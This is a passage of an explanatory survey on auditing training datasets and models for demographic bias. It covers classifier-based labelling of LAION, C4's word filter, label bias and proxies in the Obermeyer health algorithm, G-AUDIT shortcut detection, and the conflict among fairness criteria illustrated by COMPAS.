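The correction works only if the error rates hold for the dataset under audit, and rates from clear portraits may not hold for blurry web pictures. Error rates can also vary between groups. The race classifier for LAION-400M wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true share of White people is probably higher than they measured.

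The choice of classifier can matter more than the size of the sample. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on the same 79,902 faces. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% as male. By FairFace's labels, Black women were slightly more common than the separate shares of women and Black people would imply, but by DeepFace's they were less common. The paper reports a sampling error of about half a percentage point, much smaller than the difference between the classifiers. That error doesn't account for pictures that were no longer available, and the researchers could download only 46% of those they had sampled.

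In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) account for the classifier's errors when statistically testing whether a dataset matches a reference population. They first measure the classifier's accuracy on faces that people have labelled. If it is 95%, they replace a random 5% of the classifier's labels with random draws from the reference population and run the test. They repeat this many times and take the median p-value. For example, if the classifier labels 460 of 1,000 faces as women and the reference population is 50% women, at 95% accuracy they would replace 50 labels with coin tosses, which gives 462 women on average.

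The random draws pull the result towards the reference, so this method guards against false alarms but cannot find a gap hidden by the classifier's errors. In the example where 40% were women but the classifier estimated 48.2%, the method would move the estimate closer to 50%, further from the truth. In Lafargue and colleagues' experiments, 20 of 135 comparisons with a reference passed with the adjustment and only six without it. In a second test, which compares the ages and skin types of men and women, the adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the audit more lenient. They acknowledge that this second test accepts "no difference" too readily, and say they did not want frequent false alarms to put people off using it. A dataset that fails the adjusted tests probably has a gap, but a pass is weak evidence that it has none.

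### Appearance and identity

Even a classifier that always agreed with human annotators would record only how people look to others, so Girrbach and colleagues write of "perceived" gender and race. Appearance is the right thing to measure when an auditor wants to know whether a model will associate darker faces with crime words, because appearance is the only information the model has about them, but it is a poor guide to whether the data includes Latino people.

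The classifier learned the category "Latino" from the 2.7% of candidate boxes that the three models labelled Latino based on appearance. It found 91% of the Latino people in the test, but the test included only people who looked Latino by the same standard. The classifier may well have labelled other Latino people "White" or "unclear", so the method may partly explain the small Latino share in the results. The two human annotators also found this category hard and often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

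Non-binary people do not appear in the results because the team used only binary gender categories. They argue that pictures rarely reveal a non-binary identity, and they acknowledge that leaving it out adds to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets. They release the gender and race labels only on request and forbid their use for surveillance. For future collections, they recommend asking people how they identify, as FHIBE did, but nobody can ask the people in pictures already scraped from the web.

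### Text and the filters that shape it

Auditors can count some signs of who is in a text, such as pronouns, without a classifier. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) proposes organising audits around who is in the data, what content is in it and how the two are associated. For every analysis, the auditor notes whether it counts something in the data directly or relies on a classifier's inference, such as the topic of a document.

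A trial of the framework on C4, a large collection of English web text, counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. These counts show who the pages are about, but women may have written many of the pages. The trial could not count non-binary people because software cannot reliably tell the singular "they" from the plural. The words most associated with "elderly" included "dementia" and "frail".

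The authorship of web text is hard to establish. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), one of the first audits of such text, examined C4, which developers used to train early language models such as T5. Dodge and colleagues considered it both infeasible and ethically questionable to identify who wrote the documents, so they estimated each document's dialect instead. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity.

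C4's creators discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without this filter to measure its effect. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of the discarded text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, and some of the pages it removed were about same-sex marriage.

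The filter explains only a small part of the shortage, though. Documents in African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents, and restoring the 42% of them that the filter removed would raise that share to only about 0.1%. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, from the way the data was collected, from other filters, or from a dialect model that learned from tweets and may miss the dialect in long web pages.

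Dodge and colleagues could measure the filter's effect only because the original web crawl was still available. An auditor who has just the finished dataset can see that a group is rare but cannot tell who removed it. Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone documenting web text describe what the filters excluded as well as what they kept.

### Who makes the datasets

For *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited the makers of data instead of the people in it. They manually traced 3,916 public datasets, covering 608 languages, to their original sources. The datasets' creators worked for organisations in 67 countries. Organisations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of the material in each medium.

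The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 if every country contributes the same amount and close to 1 if one country contributes nearly everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Like the Simpson and Shannon indices, it does not account for population, but changes over time are still informative. The number of countries and languages has risen steadily, yet by most measures concentration has not fallen significantly since 2013, partly because most new datasets are still in one language.

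An organisation's location is only a rough guide to what its data contains, since an American university may well compile a dataset in Swahili. The text part of the audit also covers only post-training data, which developers use to teach an already trained language model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. It excludes the far larger web text datasets, such as C4, from which models first learn language.

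Longpre and colleagues also found that documentation gets lost as people repackage one another's datasets. For 79% of the text, the dataset's licence did not match the restrictions on its sources.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet that accompanies an electronic component. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. Several of the answers bear directly on a demographic audit. The creators state whether the dataset identifies groups, such as by age or gender, and if so, how it identifies them and how they are distributed. They also state whether people reported this information themselves or someone inferred it, whether anyone checked it, and whether the raw data was kept.

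*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an organisation admit no training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. For a web-scale dataset, however, some of the answers will be "unknown" until somebody audits it, as was done with LAION-400M. A datasheet is also only the creators' own account. Gebru and colleagues say it is not meant to prove what a dataset contains, so an auditor should treat it as a list of claims to check.

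### When the data is closed

Outsiders cannot check these claims if the developer keeps the data private. Besides any summary the law requires the developer to publish, they have two indirect sources of evidence.

Public data from similar sources can give outsiders some idea of what a private dataset contains. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M, another collection of web pictures, and found roughly the same composition as in LAION-400M, though with more White people. A private collection of web pictures might well be similar, unless its owner has filtered or rebalanced it, which outsiders usually cannot know. Longpre and colleagues note that private datasets may fill some of the gaps they found in public ones.

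The other source of evidence about a dataset is a model trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues report that Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with models of the same size trained on LAION-400M. The LAION models had more gender bias and OpenAI's had more racial bias. The comparison suggests that the two datasets differ in some important way, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out how without the private pairs.

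Closed data can also affect audits of open data. Another team labelled gender and profession in a billion image-text pairs from the WebLI dataset, but released neither the labels nor enough detail for others to reproduce them. The race classifier that Girrbach and colleagues used on LAION-400M started from a model trained on WebLI, so any bias inherited from WebLI may have affected their labels.

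## Label bias and proxies

An auditor who only counts the people in a dataset will miss label bias, which is systematic error in one group's labels, and proxies, which are other columns that reveal a protected attribute.

Suppose 400 of the 500 men and 400 of the 500 women in the lender's table are good risks, and the loan officers labelled the men correctly but recorded 80 of the creditworthy women as bad risks. The representation difference is still 0, and the share of women labelled "good risk" falls from 80% to 64%. An auditor would notice the low figure, but the table would look the same if only 64% of the women really were good risks.

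Balancing a dataset demographically doesn't remove proxies either. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and race from microscope images of tissue. The average AUC across organs was 0.828 for sex and 0.662 for race. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Training on demographically balanced data lowered the averages only to 0.822 and 0.644.

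### The health-care algorithm

A well-documented case of label bias is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

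The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the actual cost of care that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Cost is a poor measure of need, however. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that discrimination by doctors and Black patients' distrust of the health system also contribute. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate Black patients' needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness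 Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than White patients. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have missed that the rate for Black patients was still too low. The researchers needed a separate measure of health to show this.

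Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this bias by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe this increase as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from the simulation, not from a retrained model. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, each with a different label, the change was smaller.

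| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The simulation gave a much higher figure partly because it used the conditions patients actually had that year, which a model can only predict. Even the number of conditions is an imperfect label, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. If this affects Black patients more, their needs are greater than the records show.

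The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index of health and cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the original label was the problem.

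### Removing people or corrupting their labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from label bias with the harm from underrepresentation by deliberately introducing each into datasets. They used seven public datasets, one of them with two protected attributes, giving eight settings. In each setting, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They then tested the trained models on unaltered data, and repeated each experiment ten times.

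Their main measure was the equal-opportunity gap,

$$EO = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=d, Y=1),$$

where 1 is the favourable outcome, $a$ the advantaged group and $d$ the disadvantaged one. For example, if a model approves 61% of the men who deserve approval and 53% of the women who do, the gap is 0.08. For the medical datasets, the favourable outcome is a diagnosis, because it leads to treatment.

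The table gives the average gaps. The last column is the AUC of a model that predicts the protected attribute from the other variables.

| Dataset and attribute | What the model predicts | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | Income above $50,000 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | Income above $50,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
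| COMPAS, race | No reoffending | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | Low violent crime in a community | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | Employment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, age | Good credit risk | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, gender | Disease in chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | Skin conditions | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

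Removing the disadvantaged group entirely changed the gap by 0.07 or less in seven of the eight settings. On the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as removing every woman, and flipping all of those labels did far more.

In the marital-status setting, removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap. Only 7% of them had a high income, against 45% of married people, so a model trained on both groups probably learned to give low scores to anyone who looked unmarried. A model trained only on married people applied their pattern to everyone, and it recognised 37% of the unmarried high earners, up from 29%.

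With the original COMPAS labels, the model correctly cleared 85% of the White defendants who did not reoffend and 68% of the Black ones. After the researchers flipped the labels of all the Black defendants who had not reoffended, it cleared only 22% and 7%. The gap between the groups barely changed, from 17 to 15 percentage points, because the rates fell sharply for both. White defendants were also harmed because the model had only weak proxies for race.

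### Why strong proxies amplify label bias

Suppose loan officers record a random fraction $f$ of creditworthy women as bad risks. If $Y'$ is the recorded label and $Y$ the true one, the model learns

$$P(Y'=1 \mid x) = P(Y=1 \mid x)\,\bigl[1 - f\,w(x)\bigr],$$

where $w(x)$ is the proportion of women among creditworthy people with characteristics $x$. The factor in brackets lowers the score of everyone with those characteristics, whether they are women or men.

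Suppose a woman and a man each have a 60% chance of being a good risk, $f$ is 20%, and the lender approves scores above 50%. If the other columns reveal sex perfectly, $w(x)$ is 1 for her and 0 for him. Her score falls to 48% and his stays at 60%, so the lender refuses only her. If the columns reveal nothing about sex and half of creditworthy people are women, $w(x)$ is one half for both. Both scores fall to 54%, and the lender approves both. Weak proxies spread the error over both groups rather than removing it, so the lender would refuse both a man and a woman who each had a 53% chance.

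The experiments fit this account. On Adult, where the proxies for gender are strong, flipping all the women's favourable labels cut the share of high-earning women the model recognised from 53% to 5%, while the share for men fell only from 61% to 60%. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the best proxies one at a time, the same amount of label bias widened the gap less.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on several medical imaging datasets. Where the images predicted group membership with an AUC below 0.9, the researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the AUC rose, the classifiers lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group but little on the other group.

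Label bias can also make a model encode group membership more strongly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline regions in images. As the researchers increased the corruption of one group's labels from 0% to 100%, a measure of the distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Strong group signals inside a trained model may therefore come partly from bad labels. Techniques that suppressed these signals did no better than ordinary training and could make results worse for everyone.

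### When missing people matter more

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that fairness research overemphasises underrepresentation in training data. Their evidence supports this for the kinds of data and models they used. They trained fairly simple models (logistic regressions, random forests and support vector classifiers) on five tabular datasets, and neural networks on two medical image datasets. They tested no speech recognition, face recognition or language models.

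A model trained without a group can still work for its members if the same characteristics predict the same outcomes for them as for everyone else, and if their characteristics fall within the range the model has seen. Tabular data often comes close to meeting both conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates the extreme case, using artificial data in which underrepresentation changed only the number of people in a group. Removing members at random had almost no effect on accuracy or fairness.

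Adult seems to be an exception because of the second condition. Its columns include family relationship, with separate values for "husband" and "wife". A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has almost no examples of wives. This probably explains part of the rise in the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. The gap rose further with more flexible models, from 0.10 to 0.30 for a random forest. When the researchers removed 80% of the women instead of all of them, the gap was only 0.09, so keeping a fifth was enough to prevent most of the harm. But Adult has more than 40,000 records, and a fifth of its women is still over 2,000 people, so the result provides little evidence about groups with a few dozen members.

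Images are more likely to break both conditions, as when ImageNet models labelled Indian bridegrooms "chain mail". Even so, the effect of leaving a group out of the training data varies by group. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) tested face detectors trained with one ethnic group left out at a time. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces made little difference, but leaving out Black faces made the detector worse at finding them, and it already found them less reliably than other faces.

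Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether. Their evidence for this is thin. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight settings, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status. In that setting, removing the group also narrowed the gap with the original labels.

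They warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise saving scarce, carefully labelled data about disadvantaged groups for testing, where small samples do the most harm.

### Measuring proxies and label bias

To measure proxy strength, an auditor trains a second model $h$ to predict the protected attribute from the other variables, and calculates its AUC on people it has not seen:

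$$sAUC = P\bigl(h(x_i) > h(x_j) \mid A_i = d,\ A_j = a\bigr).$$

For sex in the NIH chest X-rays it was 0.998, although no column stated the patient's sex.

A high value does not prove that the model is unfair. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that a model that uses only the symptoms of a disease may still reveal group membership, because symptoms or their frequency differ between groups. Erasing all group information would then also erase useful medical information.

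Measuring label bias is harder. Ceccon and colleagues train an ordinary model to predict the recorded label and check how well it ranks people. Let $R(g,h)$ be the chance that a random person from group $g$ with a favourable label scores higher than a random person from group $h$ with an unfavourable one. The separation difference is

$$SD = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(R(a,d) - R(d,a)\bigr) + \bigl(R(a,a) - R(d,d)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

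The first bracket compares people across groups, and the second compares how well the model ranks people within each group. If $R(a,d)$ is 0.88, $R(d,a)$ is 0.60, $R(a,a)$ is 0.80 and $R(d,d)$ is 0.72, the separation difference is (0.28 + 0.08)/2 = 0.18.

Flipping labels tends to raise the separation difference. Creditworthy women with false "bad risk" labels look like women with "good risk" labels, so the model can't easily separate them, and $R(d,d)$ falls. If the model has proxies for sex, it also learns to score women lower, and $R(d,a)$ falls. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels, the separation difference rose on nearly every dataset, though it barely changed on COMPAS. Changing the number of people or the strength of the proxies had little effect on it.

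Together with the representation difference, these two measures form a Data Bias Profile, which is meant to accompany a dataset and help developers choose a remedy. For example, the profile of the Adult dataset by marital status shows very strong proxies. Removing the column most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the gaps between groups in Adult, while the same step had little effect on Folktables, whose proxies are weak. The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias and handles only two groups at a time.

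### The need for a trustworthy label

The separation difference can be high even if every label is true, because the groups may really differ in how often they repay. Suppose half of the men in a table have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance, while for women the chances are 70% and 50%. A model that gives everyone their true chance of repaying has a separation difference of 0.38, more than double the 0.18 in the earlier example.

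Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ. This weakens their claim that the Adult profile shows considerable label bias by marital status. Married people in the data are almost seven times as likely to have a high income, which alone could produce a high separation difference.

Tests that rely on the recorded labels have the same weakness. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the labels of the loan officers who wrongly marked 80 of the 400 creditworthy women as not creditworthy. It approves all 320 women labeled creditworthy, so the measured equal-opportunity gap is zero. But it approves only 80% of the women who are actually creditworthy, compared with 100% of the creditworthy men.

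*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) used two sets of labels for the same medical images, a "silver standard" that the researchers had shown to be biased and a "gold standard" that they treated as true. Testing a model against the silver standard misrepresented its disparities between age groups, which the paper calls the "biased ruler" effect. The researchers also ruled out a simple imbalance in the number of difficult cases as the cause of those disparities.

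An auditor needs evidence from outside the recorded label. A lender could check later repayments, if it also lent to some of the people its officers had rated poorly. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. Even a small sample with reliable labels can show whether errors are more common in one group, if the auditor chooses it at random and it includes enough people from each group.

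### Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT

Variables other than proxies for race and sex can also mislead a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a model trained on skin pictures from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion and used a different camera. A model can learn to associate the ruler and that clinic's camera with cancer, and then fail on a phone picture taken without either.

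*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow et al., 2023) proposed a way to find such shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) extended the method from images to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores.

An attribute's utility is how much it reveals about the label, measured by mutual information:

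$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

Here $A$ can be any attribute, protected or not. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and a ruler appears in 80% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.72 bits once we know whether a ruler is present, so the ruler's utility is 0.28. The published scores also adjust for chance and for the number of categories.

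Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. To measure it, the auditor trains a model to predict the attribute, collects its predictions $\hat{A}$ on held-out cases, and calculates the mutual information $MI(A;\hat{A})$. An attribute with high scores for both utility and detectability is a possible shortcut.

It is easy to overestimate how detectable an attribute is from images. Pavlak and colleagues invented an attribute that was not present in the images and assigned it more often to malignant lesions. Models still predicted it better than chance because they detected malignancy, which was correlated with the attribute. Measuring detectability separately among malignant and benign lesions avoids this error, and in this case it correctly gave a result of about zero.

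This correction suits data where the disease causes the appearance of the image, but it can mislead for data where the inputs cause the outcome. If both wounds and disease can kill, a patient who died without wounds is more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among all patients. For such data, the auditor measures detectability across all cases together.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 skin pictures from a dataset called ISIC 2019, leaving out any with missing attributes.

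| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores are properties of the image rather than the patient. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a model could still predict their original height and width, probably from traces of the camera or clinic.

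In the ruler example, even a utility of 0.05 would mean a ruler in about 63% of malignant pictures and 37% of benign ones. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers gave the pictures an artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a model, and tested it on pictures where the association was reversed. The AUC for detecting malignancy fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and few real clinics would reverse the pattern completely.

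They also examined 5,201 passages from medical records that models had to check for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Specialty is a proxy for race and sex, so this result does not make them irrelevant. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

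In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on the hospital's habits as well as the patient's condition. Other detectable attributes, such as ventilator use, may be medically relevant to the risk of death. The scores don't show whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate warning sign, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts.

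G-AUDIT also takes the labels as given. Suppose 20% of lesions on darker skin and 16% of those on lighter skin are malignant, but doctors miss a fifth of the cancers on darker skin and none on lighter skin. The recorded rate is then 16% for both groups, and the utility of skin colour is 0. The score of 0.000 in the skin pictures is therefore not evidence that doctors diagnosed darker-skinned patients correctly.

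## Testing whether a model treats groups differently

Five criteria account for most of the debate over which rates a model should equalise across groups. Four of them require a record of each person's true outcome, so label errors distort the results.

### Five criteria and the complaints they answer

In the lender's case, $\hat{Y}=1$ means approval, $Y=1$ means repayment, and $R$ is the model's score. Each criterion requires some quantity to be the same for men and women.

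| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ | The lender approves a smaller share of women. |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ | Women who would repay get refused more often than men who would. |
| Equalised odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ and $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A)$ | The model's mistakes, in either direction, fall unevenly on men and women. |
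| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A)$ | An approval is a less reliable sign of repayment for one sex. |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A)=r$ for every score $r$ | A score of 0.7 means one thing for a man and another for a woman. |

Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that a tester can check without waiting to see who repays. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and approving the same share of women almost at random, which can happen without malice if the lender has little data on women. And if men and women repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a predictor that approves exactly the people who will repay.

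"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed two measures, equal opportunity and equalised odds, both of which a perfect predictor satisfies. Equal opportunity compares groups' true positive rates, which in lending are the share approved among applicants who would repay. Equalised odds also compares false positive rates, the share approved among applicants who would default. To satisfy either measure, a lender whose model is less accurate for women must improve it or give up some accuracy for men, so the lender bears part of the loss from poor predictions that would otherwise fall on women.

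Predictive parity and calibration matter most to the person using the model. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, between groups. Calibration compares repayment rates between groups at each score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if a score is not calibrated within each group, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

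Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Half the approved men score 0.6 and half score 0.9, while all the approved women score 0.6. Then 75% of the approved men will repay, but only 60% of the approved women will.

### Why the criteria conflict

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. Let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $v$ the precision. The share of the group that the lender approves and that repays is $tp$, and the share that it approves and that defaults is $f(1-p)$. Precision is therefore

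$$v = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and the same $v$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, each with a true positive rate and precision of 0.8.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get approved | 400 | 160 |
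| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Would default and get approved | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The lender could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by approving 160 of its defaulters instead of 40. That would satisfy equalised odds, but precision in the second group would fall to 50%. The approval rates would be 50% in the first group and 32% in the second, so the model would also fail demographic parity.

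Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration, for the people who would repay to have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and for the people who would default to have the same average score $x$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$py + (1-p)x = p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If $y$ is 0.8, $x$ must be 0.2 in the group with a base rate of 50% and 0.05 in the group with a base rate of 20%. The two groups can have the same $x$ only if $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies when a human loan officer assigns the scores.

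### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending. The "positive" result here is the unfavourable one, so a false positive is a defendant rated higher risk who did not reoffend.

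| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk score as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica's analysis showed that it was calibrated by race. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that the tool might look unbiased to a judge, but argued that it looked very different to a defendant it had wrongly classed as a future criminal.

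Both sides' numbers were roughly right. Chouldechova showed that because the base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates of some kind. The base rates alone did not determine how unequal those rates would be. If precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.9.

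Those base rates are questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica also mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data, and that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction affects precision but hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only among non-reoffenders, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among reoffenders.

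The dispute was about race, but the same data show a clearer problem with how the scores treated men and women. Among defendants with scores of 8 to 10, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who read a high score the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

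### Choosing a criterion

Since the criteria conflict, a tester has to decide which errors matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further review, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It suggests calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

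A system can sometimes have both a calibrated score and equal error rates if the two requirements apply to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps the score calibrated and equalises the error rates of the yes-or-no recommendation that accompanies it, and reports that this removes the imbalance in COMPAS's risk classifications. The arithmetic above still applies to the recommendations, so their precision will differ between the groups.

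A simple way to equalise error rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's. But some people in the second group are then labelled "high risk" with scores that would be labelled "low risk" in the first group.

Equal false positive rates have also drawn criticism, including from the philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). One weakness is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 of 500 harmless defendants, a rate of 20%. The police then arrest another 500 people from the same group for trivial reasons, and the tool correctly gives all of them low scores. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although nobody's score has changed and the group is worse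 off.

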